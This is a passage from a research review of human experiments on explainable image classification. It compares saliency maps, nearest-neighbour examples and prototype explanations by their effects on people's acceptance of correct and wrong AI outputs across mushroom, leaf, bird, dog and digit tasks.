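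More looking led to few additional rejections of wrong advice. People accepted 43.5% of it with the card and 48.8% without. Each group made about 168 such decisions, so the difference is roughly nine decisions, and Han and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. Frequent glances can also indicate uncertainty. Still, the contrast with the boxes suggests that the form of a highlight matters, since a box presents a region as the AI's finding, while the card gave people something to look for themselves.

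### Examples and warnings before using saliency maps

Designers can also show people examples before they start work, to teach them when the AI is reliable. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 UK residents. Each person assessed an AI's output for 15 images of skin lesions. Every image came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map.

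The researchers varied only the introduction. One group saw no examples, a second saw examples of confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and was warned, with a demonstration, that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction and the map, even though the lesion was the same.

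Confident and unconfident examples did not lead to different levels of trust. The only consistent difference was between people who received the warning and people who saw no examples. It appeared in their ratings of individual predictions, but not in a general trust questionnaire after the researchers controlled for prior attitudes. Participants' ratings did not match the AI's performance more closely over the 15 cases, but they had little opportunity to learn because they did not see the true diagnoses.

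Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction, but their figures support this less strongly than they appear to. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, which they measured as the distance between a person's trust ratings and the AI's performance. But on most of their measures the AI's performance differed between the sets, so this distance would vary even if everyone gave identical ratings. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, and the introduction explained a further 5.4%. Participants were not asked to accept or reject the AI's output, so the study does not show whether a warning about saliency maps would change compliance.

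## Mushrooms and leaves: similar examples in unfamiliar categories

*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 501 people used an AI's help to decide whether to pick mushrooms. Similar images improved their decisions more than saliency maps did. In the baggage experiment, by contrast, people who saw similar images accepted more of the AI's errors than people who saw maps. In the mushroom team's two earlier experiments, people saw maps and similar images together.

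### Maps and examples in one display

In *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, an account of the whole project, the team says it chose mushroom picking because mistakes are dangerous, many Austrians and Germans know the hobby, and a photograph shows much of what is needed to identify a mushroom. About 30 grams of death cap can kill a person, and an inexperienced picker may mistake it for a parasol, a popular edible mushroom.

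In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) sent 410 people on a virtual hunt for stew ingredients. Participants saw one mushroom photograph at a time, with the output of a fictitious phone app called Forestly. They judged whether the mushroom was edible, decided whether to pick it, and rated their trust in the app.

The outputs came from a real convolutional network, which the researchers trained on several thousand mushroom photographs and deliberately left weak enough to make mistakes. They went through hundreds of outputs and chose the test photographs by hand, all of species with lookalikes. The app showed every participant a ranked list of the most probable species, with the probability and edibility of each, and an overall edibility score that combined these.

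One group also saw a Grad-CAM map and, for each species on the list, the most similar training photograph of that species. If the list had "parasol" first and "death cap" second, these participants could compare the new photograph with an example of each species. The comparison group saw the same names, probabilities and edibility ratings, so they also knew that the mushroom might be a death cap, but they had no example photographs to check it against.

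People with the explanations made significantly more correct decisions, and their trust was more appropriate. Some participants in each group received a short lesson on how the AI worked, which had no significant effect. The researchers also did not find that knowledge of mushrooms or AI affected performance, although they had developed the mushroom test with specialists and included questions from easy to very hard.

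Like team accuracy, a score for correct decisions treats leaving an edible mushroom behind and picking a poisonous one as equally bad. In the game the researchers built for their later experiments, these errors have different consequences. A single poisonous mushroom ruins the stew, while an empty basket leaves the guests hungry.

### The repetition at an art festival

Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues repeated the comparison at the 2021 Ars Electronica Festival in Linz (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making*, 2023). They built an indoor forest with 80 potted plants, birdsong recordings and the smell of pine. Visitors searched it for model mushrooms and scanned a code on each with a tablet, which then showed a photograph and the app's output. Of 466 visitors, 328 provided usable data. Some had no time to finish, and the researchers excluded people who had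 played together, such as parents with children.

Visitors who saw maps and similar photographs again judged edibility and decided what to pick better than those who saw only the AI's output. This time, the explanations did not significantly affect trust or acceptance of the app. The festival sample was somewhat smaller, so the study could have missed a modest effect on trust. The effect on decisions is more dependable because it recurred under the same conditions. In the baggage experiment, similar instances also changed what people did without clearly changing what they said about the AI.

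The improvement may be smaller for ordinary mushrooms. To keep the game short, the team used only the ten mushrooms that had produced the most varied results earlier. Explanations can change more decisions about such mushrooms than about those that nearly everyone judges correctly.

### Separating the maps from the examples

Many festival visitors told Humer and colleagues that they had looked mostly at the similar photographs. Most seemed to find the Grad-CAM map hard to understand and use. The team therefore divided the 501 participants in an online version of the game into groups that saw either no explanation, similar photographs, a Grad-CAM map or concepts from network dissection.

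Network dissection labels individual units of a neural network with the visual concepts they respond to. For each mushroom, the app showed the units that mattered most to the classification, each with its concept name and a map of where in the photograph it had responded.

Similar photographs improved the accuracy of decisions the most. Humer and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM maps may be less useful to ordinary users than researchers expect. Their result also shows that the earlier benefit with mushrooms did not depend on seeing maps and examples together.

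The effects varied between mushrooms. Before the experiment, the researchers had sorted the explanations into those that made the AI's output look sensible and those that raised doubts about it. Either kind can be useful or harmful, depending on whether the output is right:

| | AI output correct | AI output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation reassures | Supports a correct output | Misleads |
| Explanation raises doubts | Undermines a correct output | Exposes the error |

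Suppose the photograph shows a death cap and the app lists "parasol" first. A Grad-CAM map that highlights only the forest floor exposes the error, because the evidence did not come from the mushroom. A map that highlights the cap looks reasonable and misleads the user. Similar photographs expose the error if the example parasol has a scaly brown cap, unlike the new mushroom, and the example death cap beside it is a close match. They mislead the user if the nearest parasol in the training data happens to be pale and photographed from the same angle.

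All three kinds of explanation seemed to work best when they supported a correct output or exposed a wrong one. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* names similar photographs and concepts as the clearest cases. For two of the mushrooms, the AI was wrong and the similar photographs raised doubts about its output. People who saw the photographs made far more correct picking decisions on these two than the other groups did. Kayser and colleagues found a related pattern with chest radiographs, where saliency maps helped or harmed depending on whether their quality matched that of the AI's advice.

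Two mushrooms chosen by the researchers are a small basis for a general claim about catching errors. The average benefit of an explanation depends on how often it fits the correctness of the output. In a hypothetical example, if an explanation that fits raises people's accuracy by 20 percentage points and one that doesn't lowers it by 10, people benefit on average only if more than a third of the explanations fit. The researchers deliberately included explanations of both kinds, so the proportions in the experiment may not match those that a mushroom picker would meet in a forest.

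### Leaves and the nearest alternatives

*How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) provides clearer evidence on whether people accept right and wrong outputs. The researchers asked 33 staff members of a US research laboratory to act as assistant botanists and decide whether to follow a classifier's identification of leaves from ten plant species, such as hazel and primrose. Most people cannot name these species from a leaf, but they can compare one leaf with another.

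The researchers chose the examples with a method they call Escape Routes, which looks for leaves on the border between species. If the classifier has labelled a new leaf "hazel", the method works as follows:

1. Link the new leaf and all the training leaves to their nearest neighbours, typically eight each. The distances come from the classifier's own scores.
2. Find the shortest path along these links from the new leaf to each training leaf.
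3. Follow each path outwards and cut it off after the first leaf that is not hazel.
4. Remove any hazel leaves that do not lie on a path to another species.

The remaining hazel leaves form a gradual progression toward the nearest leaves of other species. If one of those other leaves looks more like the new leaf than the hazel leaves do, the label may be wrong.

The same examples appeared in three layouts. A grid gave each species its own column, a tree branched from the new leaf towards the other species, and a graph showed further links between the examples. Participants also worked without any examples. They completed all four conditions twice, two to five days apart, once with photographs and once with rose charts, in which each petal stands for a measurement of the leaf, such as its elongation.

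In each of the eight conditions, participants judged 27 leaves, of which the classifier had identified 20 correctly and 7 wrongly. After each decision, they learned whether the classifier had been right. Yang and colleagues measured what people did, so their "appropriate trust", "overtrust" and "undertrust" are appropriate compliance, over-reliance and under-reliance.

They report the differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The table gives the values they quote as examples, with 95% confidence intervals.

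| Comparison | Appropriate compliance | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples vs no examples | 0.84 (0.58 to 1.11) | −1.01 (−1.66 to −0.42) | −0.41 (−0.58 to −0.22), photographs only |
| Photographs vs rose charts | 1.90 (1.60 to 2.20) | −1.63 (−1.88 to −1.40) | −1.13 (−1.33 to −0.90) |

With photographs, examples led participants to accept more correct outputs and fewer wrong ones. Participants made good decisions almost every time, although following every recommendation would have been right only 74% of the time. With rose charts, examples still reduced over-reliance, but their effect on under-reliance was inconclusive. Participants apparently found the charts too hard to read to be convinced by a correct output.

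Layout mattered less. With photographs, the three layouts led to similar decisions, though participants found the grid the most helpful. With rose charts, most also preferred the grid, but participants made better decisions with the tree. As with the radiograph displays, people's preferences did not reliably predict which display led to the best decisions.

The feedback after every leaf could account for some of this success, because participants could learn from it which differences between leaves mattered. It would not explain why they did better with examples than without, since they got feedback in every condition and the researchers balanced the order of the conditions. Participants could also adjust a meter at any time to show how much they trusted the classifier. When the examples were photographs, they tended to lower the meter for a wrong output before they saw the feedback, so they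 were noticing errors for themselves. The experiment included no saliency maps, so it shows that examples can help but not that they are better than maps.

### Why examples helped here and not in baggage screening

Wang and colleagues cite the mushroom and leaf experiments as reasons to expect that explanations would help people judge an AI. But the examples in those experiments differed from theirs in several ways at once:

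| | Baggage | Mushrooms | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the examples | Predicted class only | Each of the most probable species | Predicted species and its nearest alternatives |
| Labels | The same name for both examples | Species and edibility | Species |
| Familiarity of the categories | Everyday objects | Species with lookalikes | Species that most people cannot name |
| Feedback | After the last bag, or on opening a bag | At the end of the game | After every decision |

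The best-supported reason for the different results is the source of the examples, because Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied only that. In their study, 60 people saw five similar photographs and decided whether to accept a classifier's identification of a bird. They were right 54.55% of the time when all five photographs showed the predicted species, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 64.58% of the time when each showed a different one of the five most probable species.

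If half of the classifier's outputs had been wrong and people had accepted correct ones equally often with both displays, that ten-point gain would mean that people accepted wrong outputs 20 points less often. The lookalikes may also have made people doubt some correct outputs, in which case acceptance of wrong outputs must have fallen by more than 20 points.

The bird results also suggest that examples do not always help people who do not know the categories. Most people cannot tell similar species of tern apart, yet examples from the predicted species helped participants little. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier bird experiment by Taesiri and colleagues in which people who saw such examples accepted 81.5% of the wrong outputs.

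Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested the effect of familiarity directly. They showed each of 96 native English speakers a network's classifications of handwritten digits, some in ordinary Arabic numerals and some in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. They matched the two sets of images for variation in appearance. Each classification came with the three most similar training images. Participants rated their agreement with each classification from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 or 5 as judging it correct and 1 or 2 as judging it wrong.

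| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that people judged correct | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs that people judged wrong | 77% | 43% |

Errors were much harder to catch in unfamiliar Kannada digits than in Arabic numerals, even with examples on the screen. People spent about 15 seconds on a wrong output in either script, so they were not simply rushing through the Kannada digits. They also didn't seem to notice that the examples weren't helping them catch errors, since they rated the examples' helpfulness for wrong outputs at 3.7 out of 5 with Kannada and 3.5 with Arabic numerals.

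Ford and Keane conclude that examples did not improve people's ability to spot errors in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment cannot show this, because every participant saw examples. People caught 43% of the errors, and might have caught fewer without the examples. The experiment shows that familiarity affects how well people judge an AI, but not whether familiarity changes the effect of examples.

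An earlier experiment by Kenny, Ford, Keane and colleagues did compare people with and without examples, but only on Arabic numerals. People who saw examples still recognised the network's errors but rated them as less wrong. The examples did not change ratings of correct outputs. These findings resemble the baggage result, which also came from familiar categories.

Familiarity could therefore still be part of the explanation. A direct test would show people familiar and unfamiliar categories, each with and without examples. The mushroom and leaf experiments offer only indirect evidence, because they measured what people already knew instead of varying it. Knowledge of mushrooms had no detectable effect on performance, and the results for familiarity with leaves were inconclusive. Neither result shows whether examples helped beginners more than experienced people.

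The mushroom, leaf and digit experiments did not vary the labels separately from the images. In the mushroom app, a label could matter a great deal, because a photograph marked "poisonous" warns pickers even if they have never heard of the species. But the comparison group saw the same warning in words, so labels alone cannot explain the benefit of the photographs. Testing the same photographs with and without names would show how much of the benefit depends on knowing that two similar mushrooms belong to different species.

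The AI's errors also differed in kind. Every mushroom and leaf belonged to some species, so when the AI named the wrong one, the examples could still include the right one. This could not happen with false alarms in the baggage experiment, because those bags held nothing prohibited.

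## Photographs and dog breeds: attribution maps against nearest neighbours

Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared saliency maps with similar instances, or nearest neighbours, on familiar and unfamiliar categories. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and, in most groups, an explanation, then said yes or no when asked if the label was right. Participants who said yes were accepting the classifier's label, so the answers measure compliance directly.

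### Displays and images in the 2021 experiment

The researchers recruited 320 lay participants. Of these, 161 judged photographs from ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and 159 judged pictures from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. The labels came from ResNet-34, a network that researchers often used at the time, which classified about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Each participant worked with one of five displays:

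- the label and the classifier's confidence score, with no explanation
- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map, which comes from a search for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score
- a salient-object map, which highlights the most conspicuous object and doesn't involve the classifier
- the three nearest training photographs from the predicted class

Everyone saw the confidence score and, before each question, a definition of the predicted category and three sample photographs of it. Even the group without an explanation therefore had examples, and the nearest neighbours added three closer matches.

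For each collection, the researchers used 150 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 that it had mislabelled, and 150 adversarial images, which are photographs altered slightly to make the classifier err. About two-thirds of the labels people saw were therefore wrong. Among the unaltered images, labels with high confidence scores were wrong as often as they were right.

### Acceptance of right and wrong labels

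The table gives the results for the unaltered images.

| Display | Photographs: correct labels accepted | Photographs: wrong labels accepted | Dogs: correct labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.6% | 39.2% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Salient-object map | 83.8% | 39.6% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
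| Nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

Nearest neighbours were the only display that clearly improved both rates on everyday photographs. Each rate for wrong labels is based on roughly 300 answers, so a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. With the adversarial images included, people who saw neighbours were right 76.1% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw Grad-CAM (72.6%) or salient-object maps (72.1%).

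People may have had good reason to accept some of the labels counted as wrong. The researchers examined photographs that the classifier had mislabelled with medium confidence and that people shown nearest neighbours had accepted. About 63% of these had debatable official labels. In one, the official label was "spider web" and the classifier had named the spider.

On dog breeds, showing nearest neighbours raised acceptance of wrong labels by almost nine points and of correct labels by about four. Extremal perturbation maps had nearly the same effect. With the adversarial images included, participants shown either explanation were significantly less accurate than those shown none.

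Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the collections to how much the categories look alike. When the classifier mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, the neighbours were parrots with obviously different colour patterns. When it mistook an Eskimo dog for a malamute, the neighbours looked almost identical to the dog in the picture, and the maps highlighted its face, which made the wrong classification look justified.

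Participants said they knew the category in 79% of the photograph trials and 43% of the dog trials, but knowing a breed changed their accuracy by at most about two points, and sometimes lowered it. Resemblance between breeds may therefore have misled people more than unfamiliarity did.

On photographs, people were not significantly more or less accurate with salient-object maps than with the two kinds of map derived from the classifier. On dogs, people with salient-object maps accepted fewer wrong labels than any other group, but also fewer correct ones. The researchers think that poor highlights, which covered the whole dog or even the background, made people less willing to accept labels in general. People with these maps accepted correct labels about 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones, the same gap as with Grad-CAM or no explanation, so they were more sceptical but no better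 at telling correct labels from wrong ones.

### People against the classifier alone

The researchers also calculated how well a computer would do without people if it accepted every label above a confidence threshold and rejected the rest. They call this rule "AI-only", but the group of participants that corresponds to an AI-only condition saw only the confidence score. To compare the rule with people, they reweighted people's answers to match the usual mix of easy and hard images in each collection.

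On everyday photographs, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, people with only the confidence score 84.8%, and people with maps up to 88.8%. On dogs, the rule was right 81.1% of the time. People did worse than the rule whether they had the confidence score alone or any of the maps; the researchers quote 76.5%. Accepting every label would have been right about 77% of the time. The maps cannot fully explain the shortfall on dogs, since people without them also did worse than the rule.

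People shown nearest neighbours reached 82.9% on dogs, the best result, although they did slightly worse than the group without an explanation on the unweighted set. The results differ because 71% of ordinary dog pictures are easy, meaning that the classifier labels them correctly with high confidence. Neighbours raised acceptance of those labels from 86.7% to 97.5%, which added 7.7 points to overall accuracy, more than people lost by accepting additional wrong labels.

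### Adversarial images and expert users

Every label on an adversarial image was wrong, so people should have rejected them all. On photographs, people with neighbours rejected 75% and people without an explanation rejected about 71%. On dogs, the published averages imply that neighbours lowered the rejection rate from about 68% to 58%. People caught these errors more often than ordinary ones, probably because the classifier's ordinary errors tend to be on images that also confuse people, while an attack can make it mislabel a clear photograph.

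The researchers repeated the ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who used neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time. Lay users also did better with neighbours, but with so few experts, one or two people could account for much of the difference. The experts did no better than lay users when using neighbours and somewhat worse when using Grad-CAM, so knowing how a map works did not obviously help them use it.

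### Matching patches between the image and its neighbours

A similar image does not show which similarities count. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tried to supply this by marking matching parts on the image and its neighbours. Their classifiers work as follows:

1. Find the 50 training images closest to the new image as a whole.
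2. Divide the images into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, and match patches of the new image with patches of each candidate.
3. Rank the candidates again by their five best-matching pairs of patches.
4. Output the most common label among the top 20.

People then see up to five of the top images from the predicted class, with boxes around the matching patches. The classifier bases its output on these neighbours. Comparing patches instead of whole images can also change the label. A classifier that compared whole images labelled an ibex against a blue sky a "parachute" because parachute pictures have similar skies, while patch matching found other ibexes.

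The researchers tested two versions of the method with 709 people, about 60 for each combination of display and collection. Half of the labels were wrong. The table shows the results on 200 bird species for CHM-Corr, the version that did better. Some of the rates are calculated from the published accuracy and overall acceptance.

| Display (birds) | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
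|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 58.8% |
| Neighbours by whole image | 96.3% | 66.8% |
| Neighbours by matching patches, boxes hidden | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Neighbours by matching patches, boxes shown | 86.0% | 46.6% |

The last two rows give the clearest comparison, because the classifier and the method of choosing neighbours were the same. When the boxes were shown, acceptance fell by about 15 points for wrong labels and about 7 points for correct ones. People became more sceptical, but also better at telling right labels from wrong. The researchers suggest that the boxes gave people specific reasons to disagree, such as a box on uninformative background.

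The benefit of this caution depends on how accurate the classifier is. Patch boxes would make people more accurate than no explanation only if the classifier were right less than about 76% of the time, and this one was right on 83% of bird images. The comparison is rough because each classifier's users judged different images.

The same trade-off appears in the bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2023). When the neighbours came from five species instead of one, acceptance of wrong labels fell from 77.7% to 50.7%, but acceptance of correct labels also fell, from 91.0% to 79.8%. That change makes people more accurate overall only if the classifier is right less than about 71% of the time, and theirs was right 88.6% of the time. Both displays would suit work in which accepting a wrong label does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

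A designer can also have the system accept confident labels automatically and leave the doubtful cases to people. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) estimated how this would affect accuracy. On birds, it raised accuracy by 0.8 points over the CHM-Corr classifier alone, but with whole-image neighbours it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. On everyday photographs, it raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, both with patch boxes and with no explanation.

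The results for everyday photographs also conflict with the 2021 results. People without an explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 77.2% for those shown CHM-Corr and 75.8% for those shown whole-image neighbours. They accepted about 29% of wrong labels, compared with 40% for CHM-Corr and 44% for whole-image neighbours. The conflict may come from the images, because people without an explanation judged a different classifier's errors, while everyone in the 2021 experiment judged errors from the same classifier. The 2021 comparison is therefore better evidence on whether neighbours help with familiar objects, though it found only a small difference for wrong labels.

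A follow-up by Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…*, let people choose which patches CHM-Corr used and see whether its label changed. The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about birds. They accepted 85% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones with fixed patches, and 87% and 41% with the interactive version, which was not a significant difference. People seemed to treat a stable label as confirmation. They accepted 47% of wrong labels that stayed the same when they changed the patches, compared with 35% to 38% of wrong labels that did not.

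### Belief in explained outputs

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations alone make an output believable, using 19 small studies with 950 participants in total. The studies covered four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, and BagNet is itself a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are classifiers that compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are patches of training images they have learned to treat as typical. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities, while ProtoTree uses them to answer a series of yes/no questions.

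In the agreement task, participants saw an image and an explanation and judged whether the classifier was right. The researchers hid the label so that participants could not rely on what they knew about the category.

| Method and images | Correct outputs believed | Wrong outputs believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
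| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, photographs | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, photographs | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People believed more than half of the wrong outputs in every study. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But they had no group without an explanation, because people who saw neither a label nor an explanation would have had nothing to judge. The results therefore show that these explanations were poor at exposing errors, but not that they made people more likely to believe the outputs. People who can see a label such as "lorikeet" may also reject an output that they would find convincing without it.

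A second task asked people to pick the right answer from explanations for four possible classes, which makes it harder to agree with the classifier out of habit. People with Grad-CAM chose correctly 71% of the time when the classifier was right about a bird and 26% when it was wrong, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Participants still valued explanations, saying that an AI without them would have to be 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it, depending on the risk involved.

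The prototype results may partly reflect how the researchers simplified the displays. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE separated the prototypes by class and hid how strongly each one responded, although the classifiers use that information. It also argues that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because people in their pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming, so showing the full versions might not have helped.

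Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, repeated both tasks in a pilot with 33 people and four methods, again on birds and without labels. In the agreement task, people believed 43% of wrong outputs with Grad-CAM, fewer than in HIVE, and 76% with PDiscoFormer, a newer classifier that divides the bird into parts. Each figure comes from about 50 answers. The researchers' own classifier computes each part's evidence from that part alone, so its explanations are faithful by design. It shows the parts beside those of a training image. People still believed 59% of its wrong outputs; a faithful explanation of a wrong output can look as reasonable as one of a correct output.

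*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, found only one study of prototype explanations with clinicians, by Nicolson and colleagues. In that study, ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing the AI's estimates reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but adding prototype explanations did not significantly reduce it further.

### Automatic scores and human performance

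Developers usually evaluate saliency maps with automatic scores, which are cheaper than experiments with people. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested three scores that compare a map with a box hand-drawn around the object. The pointing game checks whether the map's peak lies inside the box, the same check that Miao and colleagues used for baggage. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the highlight and the box by the total area they cover. The third score uses a box around the highlight instead of the highlight itself, and counts the map as correct if the intersection over union of the two boxes is above 0.5.

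For Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, these scores had correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 with people's accuracy, and so accounted for at most about 5% of its variation. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on either collection, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between such scores and people's confidence in the output.

One reason is that people can usually find the main object in a photograph without a map, and they often decided correctly even when the map missed it. Another is that the scores measure only where a map points, so a map centred on a dog's face scores well without showing whether the dog is a malamute.

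The researchers calculated the correlations using only correctly labelled images, so the figures do not show whether a better score goes with catching more errors. Only about two people judged each image with each kind of map, so accuracy on a single image is a crude measure, which would weaken the observed correlation even if there were a real relationship.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that the methods in such comparisons often have similar scores but differ in appearance and complexity. They instead varied correctness directly, using line charts in which a highlight covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the section that determined a simulated AI's decision. They showed these to 200 people and asked them to predict the decision. With charts, people lacked the everyday visual knowledge that can make up for a bad map.

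People predicted the AI's decisions less accurately with maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct maps. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Large flaws in a map can therefore affect what people learn from it, but the small differences in automatic scores between competing methods may not. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted much better than chance.

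## Predicting the classifier: which explanation reveals its mistakes

Some experiments show participants an image, sometimes with an explanation, and ask them to predict which label the classifier gave it, even if that label is wrong. Researchers use this task to measure how well people understand a classifier. That understanding matters for compliance because someone who expects a classifier to mistake umbrella shafts for wrenches can check its wrench alarms more closely and reject the false ones.

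Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021; a different team from the one that ran the leaf experiment), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, gave this task to 631 people online. They told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. For each of 150 photographs, participants chose which of two labels the robot had given. The robot was right on 50 photographs and wrong on 100. The true label was always one of the two options, and participants got no feedback.

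The classifier labelled one photograph of a barn with a weathervane "flagpole". People who recognise the barn and assume that the classifier does too will predict "barn" and be wrong. Yang and colleagues call this assumption belief projection. Someone who knew every true label and always expected the classifier to agree would predict all of its correct outputs and none of its errors, scoring 33%.

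### How Bayesian teaching chooses examples

Some participants also saw four training images, two from each category. Yang and colleagues chose these by Bayesian teaching, which treats an explanation as a lesson. It looks for the examples that would best lead a learner to the classifier's own conclusion. For the barn photograph, it works as follows:

1. Draw many candidate sets of training images, each with two flagpoles and two barns.
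2. Give each set to a simulated learner, a program that sees images as the classifier does but judges the new photograph only by comparing it with those four.
3. Calculate how probable the learner finds the classifier's label. This is the photograph's fit with the two flagpoles, divided by the sum of its fit with the flagpoles and its fit with the barns.
4. Choose a set that makes this probability high. Yang and colleagues required more than 0.8.

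Suppose, with invented numbers, that the photograph's fit is 0.06 with one pair of flagpoles and 0.01 with one pair of barns. The learner's probability for "flagpole" is then 0.06 ÷ 0.07 = 0.86, so the set qualifies. With fits of 0.02 and 0.03, the probability would be 0.4, and the set would steer the learner towards "barn". The target is the classifier's output even when it is wrong, so a "helpful" set for this photograph of a barn steers the learner towards "flagpole".

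Yang and colleagues made saliency maps by applying the same principle to pixels instead of images. They covered random parts of a photograph with 1,000 different masks, recorded the probability the classifier assigned to the label each time, and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the label probable. Unlike class activation mapping, this method needs only the classifier's outputs, not its internal weights.

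### Maps and examples in the 2021 experiment

The full explanation, with maps and helpful examples, made people better at predicting errors and worse at predicting correct outputs.

| | No explanation | Maps and helpful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Wrong outputs predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All outputs predicted | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The overall gain depends on the high share of classifier errors. People lost 6.4 points when the classifier was right and gained 11.4 when it was wrong, so the same explanation would lower their overall score with any classifier that is right more than about 64% of the time.

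Yang and colleagues also estimated the separate effects of maps and examples. In the table, β is the change in the log-odds of a correct prediction, and the odds ratio is in brackets.

| Comparison | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maps vs no maps | −0.56 (0.57) | +0.43 (1.54) |
| Examples vs no examples | −0.13 (0.88), not significant | +0.02 (1.02), not significant |
| Helpful vs "random" examples | +0.77 (2.16) | +0.06 (1.06), p = 0.08 |

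The researchers conclude that maps expose errors and that good examples confirm correct outputs. Both conclusions need qualifying.

Because one option was always the true label, people predicted an error by choosing the other one. Both figures for maps are therefore shifts away from the true label. Applied to the group without an explanation, they would lower the share of people expecting the true label from 85% to about 77% when the classifier was right, and from 67% to about 57% when it was wrong. The gap between right and wrong cases would hardly change, from 18 points to about 19, so maps made people expect more errors but barely improved their ability to tell which outputs were wrong.

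Yang and colleagues compared helpful example sets with "random" sets, which they deliberately chose to range evenly from ones that would mislead the simulated learner to ones that would convince it. The β of 0.77 therefore shows that helpful sets did better than a mixture that included many misleading ones. Examples as a whole made no detectable difference, so the helpful sets probably improved predictions of correct outputs slightly, while the mixed sets made them worse.

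Familiarity with the categories also affected predictions. When seven raters found two categories easy to tell apart, participants predicted the classifier's correct outputs more often and its errors less often, as belief projection implies. Saliency maps weakened this link, so participants became more likely to expect mistakes on images they found easy themselves. Examples helped participants most in predicting correct outputs for unfamiliar categories, such as two similar breeds of terrier, where they may have taught participants what each breed looks like.

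### How people interpret a saliency map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose an explanation of how a map changes someone's prediction. People start from the label they would expect without a map. They then compare the map with the regions they would have marked themselves to justify each label, and move towards the label that fits better. For the barn photograph, the theory reduces to

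odds of predicting "flagpole" = odds without a map × e^(λ(s_f − s_b))

Here s_f is the similarity between the map and the regions a person would mark for "flagpole", s_b is the corresponding similarity for "barn", and λ sets how strongly people react to the difference. Suppose 20% of people predict "flagpole" without a map, which gives odds of 0.25. If the map highlights the weathervane, s_f might be 0.8 and s_b 0.3. With λ = 4, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, to 1.85. About 65% of people would then predict the classifier's error, "flagpole".

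To test the theory, the researchers asked one group to predict the classifier's outputs without saliency maps and another to predict them with maps. Other people drew the regions they considered important for each label. Across 89 images, the theory's predictions correlated strongly with the answers of people who saw maps (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly).

The formula also explains why maps work poorly for mislabelled objects, such as pliers labelled "wrench". People would mark the same region for either label, so the map would not change their expectations.

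### Maps against examples on the same errors

The same research group compared the two explanations more directly in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021). They assigned 160 people to see no explanation, saliency maps, helpful examples or both. The images included ordinary photographs and "natural adversarial" ones, which are unaltered photographs that people find easy to label but the classifier confidently mislabels. The percentages below come from the researchers' regression and describe a typical participant.

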